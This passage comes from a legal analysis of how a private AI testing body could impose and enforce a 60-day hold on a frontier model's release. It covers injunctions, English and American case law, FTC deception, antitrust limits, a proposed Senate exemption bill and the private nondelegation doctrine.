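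Since a trial would take far longer than 60 days, the body would need a preliminary injunction. An American judge would consider whether the body was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. A well-supported cyber test would help the body on the public interest, though the developer's experts would presumably attack it. Delaware's Court of Chancery often gives weight to a clause in which the parties agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm.

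The body usually also has to post security to compensate the developer if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. If the security had to cover two months of revenue from a frontier model, it could exceed everything a small nonprofit owns. A judge can set a lower amount, and the parties could request one in their agreement.

A body with a clear clause and good evidence therefore has a realistic chance of getting an injunction. It needs the injunction before the release, because no court can recover every copy of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

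### What if the developer resigns?

A developer facing a hold order might leave the body and release its model anyway. American nonprofit statutes commonly let members resign at any time, but members remain liable for obligations they incurred before resigning. The dispute would therefore be about whether the developer already had a duty to wait the full 60 days when it resigned. If the agreement provides that holds survive resignation, the developer probably had that duty. Without such a clause, it could plausibly argue that its duty ended with its membership.

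The High Court's *Bradley v The Jockey Club* (2004) concerned a jockey who retired in December 1999. In June 2002 the club charged him with rule breaches committed while he was licensed, and its disciplinary committee disqualified him for eight years (before any appeal). He remained answerable for his conduct as a licence holder even after he retired. By analogy, a developer that released its model on day 5 could not escape discipline by resigning on day 6. *Bradley* offers less support for disciplining a developer that resigned before releasing its model.

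Founders could deal with this by requiring a withdrawal notice period longer than the longest possible hold. But getting developers to sign would be difficult, since those most likely to need a hold have the most reason to refuse.

### Fair procedure in American courts

A developer that agreed to a body's rules may still think the committee treated it unfairly. American courts mostly don't interfere with a private association that follows its own rules and acts in good faith. The constitutional right to due process doesn't help the developer, because it restrains government. But some states impose a common-law duty of fair procedure on private bodies that can destroy a person's livelihood.

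The leading modern case is *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000). The insurer dropped Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of preferred doctors. His contract let either side end the arrangement without cause on 30 days' notice. Potvin said other insurers and doctors' groups then rejected him too, devastating his practice. The California Supreme Court held that an insurer owes a doctor a fair procedure if it is so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. It also held that the without-cause clause could not take away that right.

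A developer in California could try to extend *Potvin* to AI testing. If every major cloud provider and insurer demanded the body's approval, expulsion might harm a start-up roughly as much as removal from the lists harmed Potvin. A company that faced a 60-day delay but had other models on sale would have a much weaker case, and the doctrine developed in cases about individuals rather than large corporations. Even a developer that won might get only notice of the test results and a chance to answer them, after which the committee could issue the same order again.

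### Nagle, Datafin and Aga Khan

English courts have sometimes dealt with similar complaints under private law, which covers contracts and restraints on a person's trade. They have also used judicial review, the procedure for checking whether a public body acted lawfully.

Florence Nagle trained racehorses, but the Jockey Club refused to give any woman a trainer's licence and licensed her head lad, a male employee, instead. Although she had no contract with the club, the Court of Appeal let her claim go ahead in *Nagle v Feilden* (1966), because a body that controls a trade arguably can't shut someone out of it arbitrarily. The club settled and gave her a licence, so the court never made a final ruling.

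*R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), a Court of Appeal case, concerned the panel that policed company takeovers in London. Datafin and a rival were bidding for McCorquodale, a printing firm. Datafin complained that the rival had broken the panel's code by secretly working with an investor, and the panel dismissed the complaint.

The panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies whose bids it judged. But the Stock Exchange treated a breach of the code as misconduct by its members, could expel them for it, and did not let them reopen the panel's findings. The government also relied on the panel instead of regulating takeovers itself, and had statutory penalties available to support it. The Bank of England appointed the panel's chairman. The court concluded that the panel was part of a governmental system and that judges could review its decisions,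 whether or not the people affected had consented to them.

Datafin still lost, because the panel had done nothing that justified intervention. The court dismissed the claim only three days after the panel's decision, but Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, said that courts should normally let the panel's decisions take effect and correct any errors afterwards with a declaration. His main reason was that thousands of investors might be trading on the assumption that a decision was valid. A model release may not involve that kind of reliance, but a judge who took the same approach would let the 60 days run out.

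The Aga Khan's filly Aliysa won the Oaks in 1989 and then failed a drug test. The Jockey Club disqualified her and fined her trainer £200. The Aga Khan sought judicial review and lost. *RSM Semi-Final Respondent E-Bundle* (Sanders and Tidmarsh, 2025) reproduces much of the Court of Appeal's judgment, reported in 1993.

Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the club regulated a significant national activity. He thought the government would probably have to create a public body if the club stopped doing so, and that anyone who wanted to race had no real alternative to its rules. But the government had never made the club part of its system of control. He therefore found that the club's powers were "in no sense governmental" and came from contracts that the Aga Khan could enforce in an ordinary lawsuit. He left open what would happen to someone who had no contract with the club.

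Later cases suggest that an ordinary lawsuit protects a member reasonably well against unfairness but rather little against a bad technical judgement. In *Mullins, Regina (on the Application of) v The Jockey Club* (2005), the judge refused judicial review but confirmed that courts can check the lawfulness of some private bodies' disciplinary decisions. In *Bradley v The Jockey Club* (2005), the Court of Appeal said that trade bodies are usually far better placed than courts to judge how serious a breach is. *Wright v The Jockey Club* (1995) held that a licensing body must act fairly but owes its members no additional duty of care. A developer whose model failed because of a careless test might therefore get a new hearing but no compensation.

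### The test for an AI body

Under these cases, an English court asks where the body's power over the particular developer comes from. If it comes only from the developer's agreement, *Aga Khan* applies and the developer has to bring a private claim. If the body can in practice stop developers who never agreed, and the government relies on it as part of its own regulation, *Datafin* allows judicial review. A developer in neither position can try arguing, as in *Nagle*, that the body controls the developer's trade and has arbitrarily shut the developer out.

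The line between public and private is vague. *Datafin Redux*, from Administrative Law Matters, discusses a later formula that requires a decision to have a sufficient public "element, flavour or character", and concedes that critics could call this formula question-begging.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI currently looks more like the Jockey Club than the takeover panel, because its founders' plan, as reported by The Information, includes no government oversight. The White House's reported instruction that the companies agree on standards before the government stepped in further somewhat resembles *Datafin*. But no official appoints the Authority's leaders, no statute backs its findings, and an English court would in any case look for involvement by the British government. That could change if ministers decided not to legislate because they thought the Authority made legislation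 unnecessary.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

The FTC might also act against developers that break public promises such as the White House accord, as the Cato Institute commentary noted. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* makes the same argument about the pledges that AI companies gave the Biden White House in 2023. It reports that the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, many of them vague or convoluted, but that most of those cases ended in settlements. Courts have therefore tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

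According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. "Material" roughly means that it could affect what the consumer does, such as which model to buy.

The accord's wording makes the first step difficult. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which nobody can prove false, and that the word "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly. The text is slightly stronger than this suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes another line, in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are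 committed to doing this". The FTC would probably build its case on that sentence, or on the dates that the companies accepted in December. It would have an even easier case against a company that falsely announced it had hired an external auditor.

Breaches could be hard to detect because, according to Mondaq, the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on deception, so rivals and customers can't sue under it, although many states have similar laws that allow private claims. A first case typically ends in an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it. None of this is likely to happen within 60 days.

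The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes how the administration, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, told the agency to review investigations and orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies that make false claims about them. In autumn 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that he has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He might not be eager to enforce the decisions of a body run by the largest labs.

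A developer that ignored the hold order would not be breaking the accord, which contains no promise to delay a model. The FTC would have a better case if the developer had advertised that it follows the body's release decisions and then released the model on day 10 without correcting the claim. A developer that publicly withdrew the claim before releasing would be much harder to accuse of deceiving new customers.

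## When does a joint restriction on releases break antitrust law?

A joint restriction on releases is most likely to break US antitrust law when competing developers decide among themselves to keep a product off the market. A body that publishes an honest test result and leaves everyone free to ignore it runs little antitrust risk. Between those extremes, the risk depends on who votes, what they measure and what happens to a developer that disobeys.

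Even if the member in the hypothetical case had clearly promised in a signed contract to obey hold orders, a court would refuse to enforce that promise if it violated antitrust law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982). The developer might well be the first to raise the issue, as a defence if the body sued for an injunction.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

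Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, because experience shows that such agreements almost always harm competition. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit output can't defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair or their motives were good. The Justice Department can prosecute these agreements as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

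Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market, for example by raising prices or reducing output. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by allowing a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Defendants win most of these cases. Under either approach, a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times its losses.

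A vote by rivals to delay a product looks like an agreement to limit output. During the 60-day delay, customers have one fewer model to choose from, and the companies that voted for it face less pressure to cut prices or improve their own models. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution-control devices. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the claim, but the case is an uncomfortable precedent for companies that want to slow a technology together.

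Competitors can't avoid section 1 by acting through a separate nonprofit. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the football teams had set up a joint company to license their logos. The Supreme Court treated the company's licensing decisions as agreements among the teams, because each team was a separate business with its own interests. Courts would probably treat the decisions of a committee of rival developers the same way.

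### Boycotts, seals and expulsions

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Guild's members designed women's dresses and agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies made by cheaper manufacturers. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide which dresses were copies, and fined members that supplied a blacklisted shop. The Supreme Court upheld an FTC order to stop these practices, and held that the Commission did not have to hear evidence about the harm caused by copying. The Court described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and punishments.

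*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer to AI testing. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those it considered safe. It twice refused the seal to a heater made by Radiant Burners. Radiant claimed its heater was safer and more efficient than approved ones, the tests followed no objective standard, and its competitors influenced the results. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the heater, which made it useless to customers. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it because a conspiracy to withhold gas would be illegal per se. The Court assumed Radiant's claims were true, so it never decided whether the tests were fair.

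The cloud equivalent would be an agreement among several hosting companies not to run any model that the body hasn't passed. A provider that makes the same choice on its own faces much less antitrust risk.

Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange ordered its members to cut the lines without giving him notice, reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that cutting him off collectively would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The exchange's duty to regulate its members under securities law might have justified the order, but the exchange could not rely on that duty because it had denied Silver any chance to respond.

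Lawyers read *Silver* as requiring a hearing whenever a private group excluded someone, until the Supreme Court decided *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* in 1985. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled Pacific without a hearing. The court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se. For the per se rule to apply, Pacific would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

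Expelling a developer from today's Frontier Model Forum would probably pass that test, because xAI competed from outside it. That would change if cloud providers or large customers began to require membership.

### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that "competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so engineers who disagreed had to ask Congress to change the law.

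Many arguments for slowing AI development rely on the claim that competition is dangerous. Developers make this claim when they defend an agreement to stop racing each other by saying that racing makes them cut corners. *Professional Engineers* makes this a poor defence in court, even though the claim may well be true.

A product standard differs, at least in principle, from the engineers' rule, which stopped clients from comparing prices however good the engineer was. A cyber test measures a particular product, and requiring products to pass it doesn't imply that competition is bad. The more closely a hold depends on the measured fault, the better the body can argue that it is enforcing a standard rather than slowing the market. It could not make that argument for an agreement that nobody will release a larger model before March.

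### Standards committees with conflicts of interest

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that many states and cities have adopted. Hydrolevel began selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking ASME about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and the market leader's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

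In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for a scheme carried out by people acting with its apparent authority, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. A testing body could face the same liability if a developer's employee used a committee post to damage a competitor. Testing bodies therefore have a strong financial reason to keep developers' employees away from decisions about particular models.

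*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many governments adopt. A manufacturer wanted the code to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires. Steel conduit producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The producers had followed the association's rules, and they argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together.

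The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was private and the steel producers had voted on a standard that hurt a competitor. It accepted that private safety standards can help consumers if they are based on objective expert judgement and the procedures stop interested members from biasing them. It added that courts examine joint efforts to enforce a standard more strictly than an agreement on what the standard should be.

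Competing developers can jointly ask Congress for a law that delays dangerous models, but imposing the delay themselves while they wait for Congress could break antitrust law.

### What protects a testing body

Taken together, the cases suggest how a testing body can reduce its risk.

- It should publish its criteria before it tests anything, and apply them equally to members and non-members. Radiant Burners' complaint was largely that nobody could say what its heater had failed.
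- People who work for a competing developer should not decide whether a particular model passes. They can help to write the test, though *Allied Tube* shows that a one-sided membership can corrupt this stage as well.
- The developer should see the evidence and have a quick appeal. *Northwest* means that antitrust law rarely requires this, but a fair hearing makes it harder to argue that the test was a pretext.
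- Customers, cloud providers and other developers should remain free to ignore the result.

Voluntary use is the most valuable protection, and it is the one that a hold order gives up.

### Three versions of the hold order

In the mildest version, the body publishes a failing grade and recommends a 60-day delay but does nothing to enforce it. *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989) would strongly support the body's defense. The Academy had described a new kind of eye surgery as experimental and urged caution, and surgeons who performed it sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the Academy had not stopped anyone from offering or buying the surgery. A developer that lost sales after a failing grade would be in much the same position as the surgeons. It could still sue if a rival had rigged the test, or if the members had secretly agreed to act on the grade together.

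A joint restriction carries the most legal risk when rival developers impose it by binding vote. A developer whose release was held would argue that its competitors had agreed to limit output, which is illegal per se. The body would reply that the hold is a limited part of a legitimate testing programme, and that courts have little experience with such arrangements and so should judge them by their effects. The body has a reasonable chance of winning that argument, given how far the court in *Northwest* retreated from automatic condemnation.

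Even under the rule of reason, the vote would be hard to defend. The members might include nearly every company that can build a frontier model, and those that voted for the hold could keep selling while the developer waited. The members would need to show a benefit to competition, such as customers' greater trust in tested models, and explain why publishing the test result would not achieve it.

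A hold is considerably easier to defend if independent experts decide on it. If they work for no developer, and the members can't overrule or dismiss them because of a result, there is much less reason to suspect a plot against a rival. Section 1 still applies, because the members agreed with one another to obey the experts. But a court would probably use the rule of reason and focus on whether the hold was longer or broader than necessary. The body should be able to explain the 60 days, for example as the time needed to fix the fault and repeat the test. If switching off the model's cyber functions would deal with the danger, a hold on the whole model looks excessive.

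If the non-member ignores the order and the members then agree to deny it computing power, data or customers, their conduct is close to that in *Radiant Burners*, however independent the experts were.

### Existing protections and their gaps

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards organisation's development of standards. If the organisation notifies the government in time, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. To qualify, the organisation must develop voluntary standards by consensus, with openness, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process. The Act also covers testing products against those standards, so it could protect an organisation that gives an AI model a failing grade. It probably doesn't cover an order to delay a release, which is neither a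 voluntary standard nor a test. It also doesn't protect the participating companies, which have the most money to lose.

A body can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that these reviews often take months, too long for an urgent danger. A body could avoid some of the delay by asking about its general procedure before any model fails. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its position.

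Regulated industries sometimes have implied immunity from antitrust law when it would conflict with another federal statute. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court barred an antitrust suit against investment banks over the way they sold new shares. The SEC had authority over that conduct and actively used it, and the court feared that antitrust juries would punish what the SEC allowed. No comparable statute governs AI releases, so the testing body cannot claim this immunity. The argument for immunity would be much stronger if Congress created a body under the SEC and let the SEC review each hold.

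State-action immunity protects private parties that carry out a state's policy, if the state has clearly chosen to displace competition and actively supervises them. The leading case is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began offering cheap teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop. The Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity, even though it was formally a state agency, because market participants controlled it and the state did not supervise their decision.

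Adequate supervision means that a state official who doesn't compete in the market reviews the substance of particular decisions and can veto or change them. The testing body would not have immunity if the state merely recognised it and left a committee of developers to issue holds.

Informal encouragement from federal officials doesn't give companies antitrust immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The White House has reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves. Under the Court's ruling, that instruction would be a weak defence, although it might make the Justice Department reluctant to sue.

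### The request for a waiver

Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay of 12 September 2026 on pacing AI development. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Officials would not have to join the talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

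An agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers or states from suing, so only Congress could grant a waiver that fully protected the companies. A waiver for conversations wouldn't cover a hold order, because a hold order is an agreement to act.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim that the companies formed an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is roughly the holding of *Professional Engineers*.

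The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, since praising an essay is not the same as promising to slow down. They also have to prove that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling against consumers who said that Google's search deals had held back innovation. Their claim failed because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. A hold order would be easier to attack on both points, because the vote would be evidence of an agreement and the finished model would be evidence of what customers had missed.

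### Enforcers and the capture objection

Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption for AI safety collaboration. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements from September. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

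The department was reportedly considering new guidance. One model is a 2014 joint statement in which the department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, notes that the agencies kept the statement when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024, and wants them to extend it to AI-specific weaknesses. Mondaq points out that coordinating release timing is more likely to raise antitrust concerns than sharing threat data, because it affects what companies sell and when. Guidance based on the 2014 statement would help developers compare test results, but it wouldn't protect an agreement to delay a release.

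Supporters of an exemption reply that uncertainty deters even harmless cooperation. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, who told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. The article also argues that a company may want to give the government more time to test a model but fear losing ground to competitors that don't. A joint delay would solve that problem but might be a per se violation. The article discloses that its writers helped shape the bill it recommends, but its account of the law on joint delays is sound. Kanter's reassurance applies much better to sharing information than to delaying a product.

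The capture objection is that the largest companies would use an exemption to protect themselves. PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the biggest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". The request also seems to have been broader than Amodei's essay implied, since Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

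The objection is strongest when the exempted companies also choose which rivals to test, as the founders of the planned Standards Authority might. It is weaker against an exemption for sharing evidence of a dangerous fault, because a company gains little market power from learning that a competitor's model can attack a power grid.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, before Amodei wrote his essay. Banks's office presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but the bill's exemption covers much more than that.

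The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information or assistance about listed AI security risks, and they could "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include models that substantially help someone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon, which could cover the fault in the hypothetical case. They also include theft by foreign adversaries, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers.

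Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for a reply, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if they failed to prove this or if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps because it kept a useful tool from people defending computer networks.

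Ten days earlier, the senators had proposed narrower wording in an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July, protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but it didn't expressly protect an agreement to delay. The later bill added that protection, which matters a great deal to a testing body.

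The sponsors' summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that boycotts and price-fixing would stay illegal, but the bill applies that exclusion only to information sharing. Developers and cloud providers that agreed to deny hosting to a non-member could therefore argue that they were "otherwise limiting" the deployment of a dangerous model, though they would still have to prove their exclusive purpose. Congress could easily close this gap by applying the boycott exclusion to joint delays as well.

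The bill doesn't appear to have become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) showed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in late July, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House version introduced on the same day. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. That provision evidently didn't settle the matter, since companies were still seeking an exemption in October, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors in November whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

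If Congress passed the bill as written, the testing body could notify the Justice Department and enforce a hold against a member that had agreed to accept holds. A vote by rivals would remain risky, because each would have to prove that taking the delayed developer's customers was no real part of the purpose. That would be much easier to prove if independent experts voted instead. The exemption would cover only American antitrust law, so a developer that also sells in Europe could still complain under EU competition rules.

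## Can Congress let a private body write the safety rules?

Congress can let a private body draft safety rules if a federal agency can reject or rewrite the drafts before they become law. It probably can't make the body's decisions legally binding without that review. This limit matters most for developers like the non-member in the hypothetical case, because an antitrust exemption would let companies agree to wait but wouldn't require other companies to wait.

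Suppose Congress required every developer to delay releasing a frontier model for 60 days if the model scored above a threshold on a cyber test, and let the testing body choose both the test and the threshold. A developer could object that a private organisation had written the law.

### The structural and due process objections

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to the separation of powers and the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. Because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, a private body may help them only if it works under a federal agency's supervision. The Due Process Clause bars the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. A company doesn't get due process if competitors with something to gain write the rules it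 must follow.

A testing body run by retired engineers with no shares in AI companies could face the structural objection but hardly the due process one. A government official with a large stake in one developer would face only the due process objection, and a committee of rival developers would face both.

The ordinary nondelegation rule is more lenient. When Congress gives power to a government agency, it need only supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy for the agency to pursue and some limits on its authority. The Supreme Court has upheld a law that let an official set "fair and equitable" prices. In June 2026 it declined to hear a case against an environmental programme, which could have led to a stricter rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). A statute requiring an agency to delay models that could seriously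 help someone attack a power grid would therefore probably be specific enough. Most courts would require more than that if Congress gave the same power to a private body.

### Poultry and coal

The doctrine's most quoted language comes from *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). A New Deal statute let trade associations propose "codes of fair competition", which became law if the President approved them. The poultry industry's code set wages and working hours, and breaking it was a crime. The Supreme Court said that Congress obviously couldn't hand its lawmaking power to trade associations just because they knew their industries well. But the Court struck down the scheme because Congress had given the President almost no guidance about which codes to approve.

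The law at issue in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let private companies make the rules. If producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, their agreement also bound the other producers in the scheme. Minimum wages were set similarly within each district, and companies that stayed out of the scheme paid a heavy tax. A small mine's largest rivals could therefore set its labour costs without any official's approval. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that it violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

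Congress then rewrote the law so that regional boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission. The producers on the boards still stood to gain from high prices, but they no longer had the final say. Developers could presumably propose AI tests if a federal agency had the same power to approve, reject or change them.

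### "Regardless of how freely given"

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service more widely available. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set what each company owes. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. Under the FCC's own rules, the nonprofit's projections count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days.

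The Court upheld the scheme anyway. It was enough that the private recommendations couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". On that reasoning, an agency that approved every test an AI body sent it would not create a constitutional problem merely by always agreeing.

The facts of the case were unusually favourable to the government, though. Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, notes that the FCC appointed the nonprofit's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures, and that the nonprofit made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". Deciding how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to release is a policy choice. *Sunshine Anthracite* supports letting a private body propose that limit, because minimum prices were also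 a policy choice, and the Court let producers propose them to a commission that could change them.

### What the horse-racing amendment changed

The litigation over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA) shows what authority an agency must have over a private body's rules. HISA's private regulator, the Authority, writes rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. It sends them to the FTC, which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them.

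Under the original 2020 statute, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with HISA and the existing rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The FTC could issue its own interim rule only for good cause and to protect horses or the integrity of racing. *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association et al v. Black et al* (Hendrix, 2022), a trial court opinion, nevertheless upheld HISA because a rule had no legal force until the FTC approved it.

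The Fifth Circuit disagreed later that year, holding that the Authority was effectively in charge if the FTC had to approve policies it opposed. This seems right, and it's consistent with *Consumers' Research*, where the FCC was free to refuse the figures it received. An agency must be free to reject a private body's proposals, even if it always approves them.

Congress amended HISA within six weeks. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, including for policy reasons. Congress borrowed the wording from the statute under which the SEC supervises FINRA. The Sixth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking system in 2023. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the court's test, under which a private entity may help a federal agency carry out the law but may not create the law.

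The Fifth Circuit also accepted the amendment, in 2024 and again in June 2026. The challengers argued that the Authority still wrote the first draft of every rule. Duncan answered that the defect had been the FTC's inability to overrule the Authority, not the drafting itself. The challengers also argued that a bad rule could bind people while the FTC wrote a replacement, but the court said the FTC could postpone the rule's effective date. Texas pointed out that the FTC, unlike the FCC, neither appoints the private body's board nor approves its budget. The court thought the FTC's final say over each rule mattered far more.

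The due process challenge also failed, largely because HISA has strict rules on conflicts of interest. No director may have a financial interest in the horses that the Authority regulates or hold office in a group that represents the industry. Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, but that doesn't clearly keep developers' employees out of the other seats. Congress would be wise to copy HISA's conflict-of-interest rules.

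The appeals courts currently agree about the Authority's rulemaking, but they still disagree about its power to investigate and punish. The Supreme Court could reopen the rulemaking question, because Oklahoma has asked it to review the Sixth Circuit's latest decision. The question presented covers both rulemaking and enforcement, according to SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on May 29, 2026* (2026). The petition was still pending on 8 September.

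### When a "private" body is part of the government

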